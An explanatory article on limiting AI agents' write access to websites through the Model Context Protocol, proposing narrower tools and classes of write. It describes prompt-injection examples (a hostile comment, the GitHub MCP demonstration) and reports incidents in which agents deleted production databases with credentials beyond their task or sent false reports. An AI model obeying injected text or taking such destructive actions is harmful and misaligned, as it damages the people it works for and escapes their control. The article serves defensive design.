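# Least-privilege write access for AI agents that edit live websites through the Model Context Protocol

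## How an AI agent edits a live website

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and makes calls to outside systems to carry out a task. With the right connection, it can rewrite a live website's contact page, publish a post or delete a tag. Agents often connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of linking language models to outside systems, which the AI company Anthropic published in late 2024. WordPress.com, a large website host, began letting agents read its sites in October 2025 and added 19 write operations in March 2026, according to webhosting.today's *WordPress.com gives AI agents write access to your site* (2026). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools for all kinds of software in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing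 share that take actions.

The practical problem is to give the agent enough access for its task and little more. Solving it requires knowing where an edit can be blocked between the user's request and the public page.

### What the agent is editing

A content system is the software that stores and publishes a website's content, and WordPress is the best-known example. It keeps posts (dated articles), pages (standing texts such as "Contact"), media files with their written descriptions, tags that group related posts, and readers' comments. It usually also holds the site's settings and its user accounts, each with a role that determines what its holder may do. An agent that edits articles is therefore usually connected to the same system that controls who runs the site.

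A new post normally starts as a draft, which only people with an account can open. Publishing it makes it available to anyone who requests its address. Feed readers, e-mail subscribers and search engines may take copies within minutes, and withdrawing the post later doesn't remove those copies. Saving a change to a page that is already public typically makes the change public too, with no separate publishing step. "Write access" can mean permission to make changes that stay out of public view, changes that appear at once, changes the system cannot reverse, or changes to the settings, users or code behind the site.

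The worked examples all use one invented site. It has 400 published posts and 60 drafts, 10 of which are under embargo and must stay private until an agreed date. Anyone can comment. Three human editors run the site with an agent that makes 120 writes a week: 100 changes to image descriptions, 12 edits to drafts, 5 edits to published pages, 2 publications and 1 tag deletion. None of these writes changes settings or user accounts.

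### The path of one write

An editor opens a chat application and types "correct the opening hours on the contact page", adding that the office now closes at six. MCP calls the chat application the host. Each client inside the host connects to exactly one server, so a host connected to a website, a calendar and a file store runs three clients. The website's MCP server offers each of the site's operations as a separate tool. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for security policy and user consent. It also keeps the full conversation in the host, so that a server receives only what it needs.

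Before the model can act, the client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The reply contains each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally defines the arguments the tool accepts. The host gives the model this information along with the editor's instruction. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, lets the server tailor the list to the permissions that accompany the request. For example, the server can omit the delete tool if the client has no permission to delete.

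The model then picks a tool. Most likely it calls a reading tool first, gets back the text of the contact page and works out the corrected version. Its next output is a structured call, which the client sends on in roughly this form (the tool name and page number are made up):

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "update_page",
    "arguments": {
      "page_id": 12,
      "content": "Open Monday to Friday, 9:00 to 18:00 ..."
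    }
  }
}
```

The client attaches an access token to its request, a credential that shows what the client has permission to do. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) traces the credentials through a request to a remote server. An authorization server, which may belong to a different organisation, issues the token after the user has logged in and consented, and the token works at only one MCP server. That server validates the token but must never forward it, so it obtains a second credential of its own to reach the content system. If the content system accepts the second credential, it stores the new text, and the next visitor to the contact page sees the new closing time. The result returns by the same route to the model, which generates a message telling the editor that the job is done.

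| Party | Credential it holds | How it can stop the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | Own login | Decline to connect the agent; deny the call, if the host asks |
| Model | None | Make no call, or a different one |
| Host and client | Access token for the MCP server | Hide the tool from the model; ask the editor; drop the call |
| Authorization server | Issues the token | Issue no token, or a narrower one |
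| MCP server | Its own credential for the content system | Reject the token, the arguments or the operation |
| Content system | Keeps the accounts and roles | Reject a change that the server's account has no right to make |

The model holds no credential, but it initiates every write, and the protocol calls tools "model-controlled". The model may well decline a bad request, but this is only a tendency and can't be relied on to prevent bad writes. Enforcement points are more reliable because they are code outside the model that allows or refuses a call before it takes effect. The host, the MCP server and the content system can each contain one.

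The Model Context Protocol requires servers to validate inputs, implement access controls and limit the rate of calls. It only recommends that a person be able to deny a call, and it doesn't prescribe how to ask for approval. The editors of the example site therefore can't assume that their chat application will show them the new opening hours before they go live. The content system may not catch a mistake either. It checks the permissions of the account that the MCP server uses, and if that is an administrator's account, it will allow almost any change.

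### Least privilege and complete mediation

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for protecting stored information, including two of the rules for placing such refusals. One of the two, least privilege, means that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error. They also noted that if someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

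Updating the opening hours requires permission to read one page and change one line of it. The `update_page` tool above grants more than that, since it accepts any page number and replaces the whole text. This is typical of tools that a developer wrote before anyone knew the task, and perhaps of any tool.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since. MCP suits this principle fairly well because each request is self-contained and includes its token. Dissanayaka advises servers to validate that token on every call. The user's consent, however, is not renewed with each call. The editor approves the connection once, and the agent may still be acting on that approval hundreds of calls later. At 120 writes a week, the example site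 reaches that point in two weeks.

A list of permissions can also understate what an agent can do. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated this by asking whether an imaginary user, O'Hara, could access file X in any way. Checking his permissions for the file isn't enough to answer this, because he might be able to change the file's access rules, or change who may change them, and so on upwards. An agent's effective authority is everything it can cause to happen at a given moment, through any credential or tool within its reach.

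Suppose the example site's MCP server offers no publishing tool, but the editor's host also has a client for a web browser, where the editor has left the site's dashboard open. The agent can then publish by clicking the dashboard's publish button. MCP keeps servers from seeing into one another, but the host gives the same model all their tools, so the agent's effective authority is at least the combined authority of those tools.

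### The confused deputy

A write can pass every permission check and still be wrong. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a compiler, a program that translates source code, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff had given it permission to write files in that directory, which also held the billing records. One customer named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

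Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the licence from the staff, with no way to specify which one a given write relied on. A confused deputy is a program like this, which has legitimate authority and is led to use it by someone who lacks that authority. Making the compiler check for the billing file's name would not have helped much, since the directory held other sensitive files and would acquire more. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Customers would have had to supply a capability for the output file, so a customer without one for the billing records could not have sent output there.

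An MCP server is in much the same position as Tymshare's compiler, because it holds the caller's token and also has its own account at the content system. Dissanayaka presents the ban on forwarding tokens as the structural defence against confused deputies. The ban stops a token from working further along the chain than its issuer intended, but it doesn't restrict the server's own account, and the compiler destroyed the billing file using its own authority. If a freelance writer with rights only to drafts connects to the example site through a server whose account can edit every page, the freelancer can edit the contact page unless the server checks each call against the freelancer's rights.

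### Text from strangers

Prompt injection occurs when a model follows text in the content it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. It lets someone without an account make changes with an editor's permissions. On the example site, an editor might ask the agent to check recent comments for complaints about the opening hours and fix whatever is out of date. One comment says that AI assistants should also replace the phone number on the contact page with a new one, which is the commenter's own. The model receives the editor's request and the comment as text in the same context. If it follows the comment, the resulting call uses a valid token and a permitted tool to edit a page that the agent had reason to edit anyway.

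Surapani and colleagues class this as a variant of the confused deputy and point out that a tool is both something to protect and a source of untrusted text, a description that fits the comment section. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to an older weakness of computers, which store programs and data in the same memory, so data can end up running as a program. The separation between instructions and data is even weaker in a language model, because any text it reads may influence what it does next.

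Agents need some instructions from outside, so filtering out all of them would not work. MCP tool descriptions, for example, are outside text that guides the model's behaviour. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site for software projects, finds that it depends on another issue, and usefully summarises both. According to the paper, whether such a change of plan is welcome depends on where the text that prompted it came from and how far the change goes.

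Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a phone app. A phone app has a more or less fixed purpose, so its developer can choose its permissions in advance and an analyst can inspect the code to see whether it needs them. An agent's calls don't exist until the user has typed a request, and the request may leave a good deal open. If an editor asks the agent to correct the opening hours on the contact page, the old hours might also appear in the site's footer, which many content systems keep among the settings, and the editor might want those corrected too. A permission that covers only the contact page blocks that correction, while one that covers settings gives the agent access it doesn't need for any of its usual 120 writes. Christodorescu and colleagues regard working out the right permissions from a plain-language task as an open research problem, and a harder one once the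 model has already read untrusted text.

Leaving the model to judge which instructions to refuse is risky because even a small error rate adds up over many attempts. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a hypothetical checker that correctly refuses 99% of the time. If a stranger posts 100 hostile comments, the agent reads them all, and each has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures could do better.

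Researchers disagree somewhat about where to put a check outside the model. Surapani and colleagues put it at the moment of the tool call, when the decision can take into account identity, permission and the origin of the request. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that checks at this last layer can leave gaps, most plainly with agents that work through clicks and keystrokes, which reveal little about what an action means. A call to `update_page` is much more informative than a click because it includes the page and the proposed text, and the token shows whose permission the agent is using. But the call doesn't show whether the editor's sentence or a stranger's comment led the model to make it. The server can still restrict the agent to page 12. The false phone number would then reach the contact page, but the agent couldn't change the 400 published posts.

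## What has gone wrong with broad write access

In the best-documented failures of 2026, an agent with a legitimate task had access to far more than the task needed, it made a mistake, and nothing outside the model blocked the call. No attacker or hostile comment was involved. Most of these agents were working on software, so they destroyed databases. But a content management system also keeps its posts in a database, and a website could lack the same limits.

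### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the company's live production database, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published most of the known details on X the next day, during the outage, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

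By Crane's account, the agent was doing a routine job in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It found the Railway API token it needed in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, but the agent used it to delete the production volume with a single request, which took nine seconds.

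In Railway's own statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms the core of this account. He agrees that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, and that Railway's API carried out the deletion immediately. Each company had good reason to blame the other, so their agreement is strong evidence for these points.

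Crane complains that every Railway token has unlimited power and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered tokens limited to a single workspace, project or environment, and that the token in this case covered the whole account. He concedes that the choice wasn't obvious when creating a token. But the tokens he lists differ in how much of an account they cover, and he mentions permissions for particular actions only for third-party apps that a user logs in to through Railway. Crane needed a token that could only change domains. A token for the production project alone might still have been able to delete the volume, so Crane's complaint seems partly right even on Railway's description.

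A delay would have helped too. When a customer deleted a volume in Railway's dashboard, the company waited 48 hours before destroying the data, but the same deletion through the API took effect immediately, with no confirmation and no way to undo it. Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to API deletions.

The state of the backups made the data loss look worse than it was. Crane found that Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, and the most recent copy he could use was three months old. On the Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps disaster-recovery copies at another site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

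Press reports differ on whether PocketOS got its data back, but restoration is better supported, since Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that both Crane and Railway say the data has been restored. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that Railway's chief executive helped restore it within an hour of stepping in. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, instead describes the loss of the months of data since the old backup as permanent, and Techzine also reports that PocketOS could not fully recover them. These two accounts match Crane's first post, which he wrote more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still couldn't tell him whether recovery was possible.

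Jacobs also describes the task differently from Crane, writing that PocketOS ran the agent against live infrastructure instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. The two descriptions are compatible because the job concerned staging, but the agent could reach a file containing a production credential, which gave it access to production regardless of the job.

Crane emphasized what he called the agent's confession. When he asked for an explanation, the model replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of what led to the call, because a model can generate a plausible account of its own conduct without consulting any record of it. The rule that the model quoted didn't cover deleting a volume, because it applied to destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Crane concluded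 that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and that the limits belong in the token system and in the code that handles deletions.

None of this went through MCP. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own MCP server as the safer route for agents. The user logs in through a browser, chooses which projects to share, and gives the agent short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent can still misuse a permitted tool, so Abdelwahab overstates the protection when he says the fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. An MCP server also doesn't remove an old token from the disk, where an agent that can run commands may still find it.

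### Live databases treated as disposable

Earlier in 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted the database behind DataTalks.Club, a site that runs online courses. Hindustan Times' *Claude AI wipes German founder’s production database, Indian-origin peer slams ‘childish’ prompt* quotes the founder, Alexey Grigorev, who lost 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboards along with the automatic backups. The agent was using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems from a written description. According to TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, the agent had created duplicates by mistake and deleted the original while trying to remove them. Amazon's cloud service restored the data within 24 hours.

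Another founder, Varunram Ganesh, blamed Grigorev's prompting and argued that the model had done exactly what he asked. Terraform can show a plan before carrying it out, and Grigorev blamed himself for letting the agent handle the plan, the execution and the deletions, which removed the last check. He now reviews every plan and runs destructive commands himself. He has also added deletion protection, a setting that blocks deletion of the database in the cloud service, which would have worked whether the prompt or the model was at fault.

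The July case had a less obvious trigger. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) describes a developer who was reworking the comparison pages of a personal website with Claude Opus 5. He had connected the agent directly to the live database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure and content. The agent used Prisma, a database management tool, to compare two versions of the structure. For this, Prisma can use a "shadow" database, which it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave Prisma the live database's address as the shadow database, and Prisma emptied the live database.

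The incident affected all 22 tables. Nearly 130 entries about software tools disappeared, as did users, reviews and likes. The blog posts table itself was lost because Prisma rebuilt the database structure from outdated files that didn't include it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI, lists the same technical cause and records that the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

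These accounts all go back to one pseudonymous Reddit user, so their agreement adds little independent support. The harm was also small. Rambler's *ИИ Claude удалил всю базу данных разработчика* relays the developer's later remarks that he had restored 96 pages, that only 21 had lacked a backup, and that the site had almost no users. Still, the mechanism is specific and plausible, and it shows how a command can destroy data even though its name, `migrate diff`, suggests a harmless comparison. A filter that looked for words such as "delete" or "drop" would have let it through.

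In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) argues that tools, not agents, are at fault in catastrophes of this kind. He writes for Prisma's blog, in a series promoting its next version, so he has a product to sell. His argument still has some force, because people should be able to delegate database work without risking everything in the database. When Prisma detects an agent, it already blocks its most destructive commands until a person consents. The developer could have set a simpler limit by giving the agent a separate test database and a read-only account for the live one.

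### Websites and content systems

There seems to be no well-documented public case, as of early October 2026, of an agent wrecking a site through the content system's own MCP tools. The nearest known case involved the July database, which held a website's blog posts, reviews and user accounts. The agent changed that database directly, and a content system's roles, drafts and revision history offer no protection against direct changes to its storage.

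One supposed case is probably a misunderstanding. Crane's post lists "a $57K CMS deletion incident" among Cursor's past failures without giving details, and HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database* repeats it as an example of AI going rogue. However, Henderson, in *Why we migrated our marketing site out of a CMS*, mentions that Cursor's content management system (CMS) had cost it nearly $57,000 in a year. Melvær, in *You should never build a CMS*, recounts how Lee Robinson deliberately moved Cursor's website off that system, using 344 agent requests and about $260. The matching sum suggests that this migration was later misreported as an accident.

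Agents have also made unwanted writes to live websites through public forms. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, Anthropic reported that Claude had sent the police a false tip about a murder and that its agents had filed 20 incomplete, false visa applications on the US State Department's site. Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* adds that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip while carrying out test tasks. Public forms don't require an editor's account, so narrowing the agent's permissions on its own site would not have helped. The tests lacked a limit on which outside sites an agent could reach.

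The lack of a clear case involving a content system is only mildly reassuring. Agents have been able to write to WordPress.com only since March, so there has been little time for failures there to become public. Small failures may also go unreported. If the agent on the example site gives a photograph the wrong description, an editor may fix it without telling anyone, or nobody may notice.

### The deleted television season

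In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge*, a reality show, about five weeks before its premiere. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server. The broadcaster, TV4, moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. The raw footage survived, but the season has to be re-edited from the beginning.

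It is still disputed whether an agent did it. According to The Insider, TV4 first spoke that day of a technical failure and said it knew nothing about the AI explanation. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an independently acting AI agent was responsible and pointed to Mastiff's failed backup. Finally, TV4 announced that its investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports the accusation in its headline and the denial further down, and notes that TV4 has kept the details of its investigation private.

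TV4 has an interest in how the incident is portrayed, and Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous. Neither version is easy to check, so the case shouldn't count as an established agent failure. The failed backup is better established because TV4 itself admits it. A working backup would have saved the season regardless of who or what deleted the files.

### Injected text and private repositories

The clearest example of prompt injection through an MCP server is a May 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories, and anyone can report a problem with a public project by opening an issue. In the demonstration, a repository owner asked an agent connected to GitHub's MCP server to look through the open issues in a public repository. The agent followed instructions that a stranger had hidden in one of the issues and published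 information from the owner's private repositories in the public one.

The researchers staged this attack themselves, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often anyone has tried it. They traced it to the design of the whole agent system rather than a bug in the server's code. In one session, the agent could read strangers' text, read private material and write in public. If the agent's token had covered only the public repository, it would have had no private material to publish.

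In this case, the write itself leaked the information. On the example site, a hostile comment could lead the agent to paste one of the 10 embargoed drafts into the contact page. The agent would need permission only to read drafts and to edit a page that is already public, so withholding the publishing tool would not prevent the leak.

### Why 188 cases give no rate

*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) is the largest collection of cases in which AI agents caused damage. It comes from Cyera, a company that sells data security products, including one for AI agents. Halamish and Tokarev began with 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from incident databases, research, the security press and discussion threads about failures. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records and reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses,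 188 of which make up the headline figure.

The figure of 188 is hard to interpret. Halamish and Tokarev define it once as cases in which autonomous AI systems directly harmed an organisation without an outside attacker, and once as cases that involved corporate production environments. Their three categories contain 59, 22 and 137 incidents, which add up to 218, not 188 or 344. Their examples range from robotaxis that stopped in traffic to a customer-service chatbot whose records were publicly accessible, neither of which has much to do with the permissions of an agent that edits files.

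The total also depends on how incidents are selected. StackGen, which sells an operations platform, searched almost 180,000 public records and found at least nine documented cases since 2025 of agents wiping data, deleting databases or destroying live systems, according to Channel Dive. Cyera lists 65 cases in its category for deletion and destroyed code alone. The two counts cover different periods and use different definitions, so they cannot be compared. Both also depend on what people choose to publish, and a deleted database is more newsworthy than a wrong date on a page.

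Even a complete count of accidents would not give an accident rate without the total number of writes, which nobody has published. The example site's agent makes 6,240 writes a year. If Cyera's 65 deletion cases came from 65 million comparable writes, the site could expect about 0.006 such accidents a year, or one in 160 years. If they came from 650,000 writes, it could expect about 0.6 a year, or more than one every two years. For the same reason, the jump in reported cases that Halamish and Tokarev find after November 2025 could reflect wider use of coding agents, as they suggest, without any agent having become more dangerous.

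The collection is more useful as a list of ways to fail. In one case, a user told Claude Code to close a single trading position, and it moved almost the whole balance, about 1,446 units of a digital currency, to another of the user's wallets. The deletion cases overwhelmingly involve coding agents that did not require human confirmation. RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома* relays Cyera's estimate that requiring human confirmation of irreversible actions would have prevented most of the 344. The estimate is retrospective and assumes that the person asked would have read the request and refused.

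A limit that works against one cause of bad edits may do little against another. Asking for confirmation could catch a misread instruction, since the user knows what they meant, but the same user might well approve a plausible edit that was prompted by a stranger's comment.

| Cause | Reported case | A similar failure on the example site | Limit that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | PocketOS, April 2026 | While tidying a test copy, the agent finds an administrator's password and deletes live posts | A credential for the task's own operations, with no stronger one in reach |
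| Mistake | Personal website, July 2026 | The agent rebuilds the live database in place of a test one | A separate test database, and read-only access to the live one |
| Mistake or misread instruction | DataTalks.Club, early 2026 | The agent clears out duplicate images and deletes the originals too | Deletion protection on live data |
| Misread instruction | Transfer between trading wallets | An editor asks for one tag to go, and the agent deletes every similar tag | Permission to delete only the named tag |
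| Injection | GitHub demonstration, May 2025 | A comment leads the agent to paste an embargoed draft into a public page | No access to private drafts in a session that reads public comments |

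## Separating reading, drafting, publishing and deleting

The token used to erase PocketOS's database could delete storage, although Crane had created it to manage web domains. A website has the same weakness if it offers an agent only two permissions, "read" and "write". An editor who wants help with one draft must grant "write", which also lets the agent publish that draft, replace the text of the contact page and delete a tag. The agent on the example site does all of these things in a normal week, but few tasks need more than one.

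A single "read" permission is also too coarse. Anyone can open the site's 400 published posts, so letting an agent read them exposes nothing private. However, an agent that can read the 10 embargoed drafts could leak them. Comments are public, but they carry a different risk because strangers write them. A careful design therefore has separate read permissions for published posts, private drafts and comments.

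### Four classes of write

A draft write changes something the public cannot see, and a live write changes something the public sees immediately. A permanent write makes a change that the content system cannot reverse. An administrative write changes the site's settings, user accounts or code.

| Class | Usual operations |
|---|---|
| Draft | Create a draft; edit its text; add a tag to it |
| Live | Publish or withdraw a post; edit a published page; change its address; schedule a post; approve or hide a comment |
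| Permanent | Delete a tag; empty the trash; delete a comment for good |
| Administrative | Change site settings; add a user or change a role; install a plug-in |

The classes overlap. Deleting a tag, for instance, changes public pages at once and can't be undone. A safe rule is to put each write in the most dangerous class that fits, with administrative writes at the top, followed by permanent, live and draft ones. Administrative writes rank highest because permission to change settings and accounts often includes permission to change the limits themselves, which is the difficulty Saltzer and Schroeder raised with O'Hara. Many settings, such as the site's tagline, are trivial, but an agent that can create an administrator's account, for example, can in effect do everything else.

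By this rule, the example site's agent makes 12 draft writes, 107 live writes and 1 permanent write a week. The live writes are 5 edits to published pages, 2 publications and 100 changes to image descriptions. This count assumes that the images appear on public pages and that those pages take each description directly from the media library. A single permission for live writes would let an agent that only needs to describe images publish posts as well. The classes reflect how exposed a write is but not how much harm it could do, so a site may want to divide the live class further.

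### Writes that are hard to place

An edit to a post is a draft write or a live write depending on the post's status when the call arrives. If an agent reads a draft at 10:00, an editor publishes it at 10:05, and the agent saves its changes at 10:06, the agent has unintentionally edited a public page. The server can prevent this only by checking the post's status when it saves the changes. If the content system keeps old versions, an editor can undo the live edit by restoring the earlier text.

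A post's address is usually one short field near the title, but changing it breaks links from other sites unless the content system redirects the old address. An editor can normally change the address back, so this is a live write. The site's general pattern for addresses is a setting, so changing it is an administrative write, and it could change the addresses of all 400 published posts at once.

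Scheduling a post belongs with the live writes, because the post will appear at the set time without any further call. An agent that could schedule but not publish could get around the restriction by scheduling a post one minute ahead. On the example site, setting too early a date on an embargoed draft would break the embargo, although the delay gives an editor a chance to notice and cancel.

Comment moderation includes both live writes and permanent deletion. Approving a held comment publishes a stranger's words on the site, and hiding one takes it out of view, so both are live writes. Approval needs particular care because the agent has to read the comment to judge it, and the text may include an instruction to approve it.

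If 40 posts carry a tag, deleting the tag leaves the posts in place but removes it from all 40, along with the page that lists them. An editor can create a new tag with the same name, but the system usually keeps no list of the posts that had the old one, so the loss is usually permanent.

Work on a draft can make material public before the draft is published. WordPress normally gives an uploaded picture a public address immediately, so anyone who finds the address can open a picture meant for an embargoed story.

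### Splitting the "update post" tool

An agent acts through tools, so these classes are useful as limits only if each tool stays within one of them. Many tools don't. A typical tool for updating posts takes the post's status as an argument:

```json
{
  "name": "update_post",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "post_id": { "type": "integer" },
      "content": { "type": "string" },
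      "status":  { "enum": ["draft", "publish"] }
    },
    "required": ["post_id"]
  }
}
```

With `status` set to `draft`, a call saves private text. With `publish`, the same tool puts the text on the public site. Anyone who grants the tool for drafting has also granted it for publishing, and telling the model to use only `draft` doesn't take that power away. Two narrower tools do:

```json
[
  {
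    "name": "save_draft",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "post_id": { "type": "integer" },
        "content": { "type": "string" }
      },
      "required": ["post_id", "content"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  },
  {
    "name": "publish_post",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "post_id":     { "type": "integer" },
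        "revision_id": { "type": "integer" }
      },
      "required": ["post_id", "revision_id"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  }
]
```

The site's owner can now give an agent access to `save_draft` alone. The line `"additionalProperties": false` makes a call with an extra `status` argument invalid, provided the server checks each call against the schema. A server that skipped this check and passed every argument to the content system might still publish the post. `save_draft` must also refuse any post that is already public, so the 5 weekly edits to published pages need a separate tool.

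`publish_post` takes the number of a saved revision and accepts no text, so the agent cannot introduce new wording between an editor's review and publication. Knowing the number should not be enough to publish. Under the Model Context Protocol's guidance, identifiers that one tool returns and another accepts are names, not capabilities in Hardy's sense, and servers should check the caller's authority on every call.

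A server can leave `publish_post` off the tool list when the client lacks permission to publish, but the protocol forbids the list from changing as a side effect of other requests on the connection. A tool called `enter_publishing_mode` that made `publish_post` appear would break this rule. Permission to publish has to come from the authorization sent with the request. The server must also refuse unauthorized calls to unlisted tools, since a client can send a call to any tool name.

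The simplest version of this split is a read-only mode, in which the server offers no writing tools. GitHub has one, which about 17% of users enable, according to the Model Context Protocol blog post *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (March 2026). This mode suits an agent that looks for outdated opening hours and reports them to an editor. It doesn't stop the agent from reading the embargoed drafts, and an agent that has to make corrections can't use it.

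A drafts-only mode would add `save_draft` and leave all publishing to people. On the example site, it would cover 12 of the 120 weekly writes. Adding a tool that can change only image descriptions would raise that to 112. The other 8 would need a wider grant or a person.

### Replacing the generic request tool

Many content systems have a web API, an interface through which programs can do most of what people do in the dashboard. A developer can open all of it to an agent with a single tool:

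```json
{
  "name": "run_api_request",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "method": { "enum": ["GET", "POST", "DELETE"] },
      "path":   { "type": "string" },
      "body":   { "type": "object" }
    },
    "required": ["method", "path"]
  }
}
```

If the server uses an administrator's account, this tool combines reading with all four classes of write. Removing `DELETE` from the permitted methods would help only a little, because a `POST` request can save a draft, publish a post or create a new administrator, depending on the path and the body. StackOne, which sells integrations for agents, calls the HTTP method "a poor proxy" even for the narrower question of whether a call is safe to repeat.

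The alternative is one named tool for each operation the agent needs, with the method and path fixed in the server's code. For the example site's most common write, it could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "set_image_description",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "media_id":    { "type": "integer" },
      "description": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 250 }
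    },
    "required": ["media_id", "description"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

This tool can't publish a post or delete anything else on the site. It can still make the wrong text public, including a sentence from an embargoed draft, though the length limit keeps any leak short. The developer also has to remove `run_api_request`, because otherwise the agent can still do everything it could before.

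Splitting tools gives the model more to read, because the host normally gives it every tool's description. The charter of the Model Context Protocol working group on progressive disclosure, which studies how to organise tools, warns that long flat lists can confuse a model, lead it to choose badly and use up many tokens. The group calls organising tools by privilege level an important problem but places it outside its mandate. The added load is small for the example site, where five writing tools cover all 120 weekly writes: one each for drafts, published pages, image descriptions, publication and tag deletion. It would be larger on a server that turned every operation of a large content system into a separate tool.

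### MCP's four hints

Separate tools also make it easier for a host to treat a publication differently from a draft edit, as long as it can tell which tool does which. MCP has had a way to label tools since its revision of March 2025. A tool annotation is a server's own description of how a tool behaves, and four of them concern risk:

| Annotation | What it describes | Default | What a client might do when it is true |
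|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties | true | Treat the output as untrusted |

A client that follows the protocol's defaults treats a tool without annotations as one that writes, may destroy data, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. But many servers ship without any annotations, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. According to olaservo (2026) in *feat(everything): add tool-level annotations to get-annotated-message*, even the project's own "Everything" example server had annotations on only one of its 18 tools before a change merged in May 2026.

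Clients mostly use the hints to decide when to ask for confirmation. For example, they may run a read-only tool without asking but show a dialog before running a destructive one. The Model Context Protocol blog post reports that, as of March 2026, no known client let users filter tools by their annotations or displayed the annotations in its approval prompts. Most clients trusted any server the user had chosen to install. According to the post, developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and rely on sandboxes, while large companies want more labels than exist.

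The hints are a poor match for the four classes of write because none of them distinguishes private changes from public ones. `destructiveHint` distinguishes destructive changes from additions, so a server could correctly mark `publish_post` as not destructive, since publishing adds a page without removing anything. A strict server author would mark `save_draft` as destructive because it replaces text, even though the public never sees the result.

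StackOne's default rule marks an action as destructive only if it deletes something. On the example site, a client that asks for confirmation before actions marked as destructive would therefore ask once a week, before the tag deletion. If replacing text also counted as destructive, the client would ask 118 times a week. In either case, it would not ask before the 2 publications.

In a March 2026 post on a blog about the Model Context Protocol, Algis Dumbris describes two further hints that would come closer. `egressHint` would mark tools that send data outside the system, and his examples include publishing content. `reversibleHint` would distinguish moving something to the trash from deleting it permanently. The two hints correspond fairly well to live and permanent writes, but neither is among MCP's current annotations.

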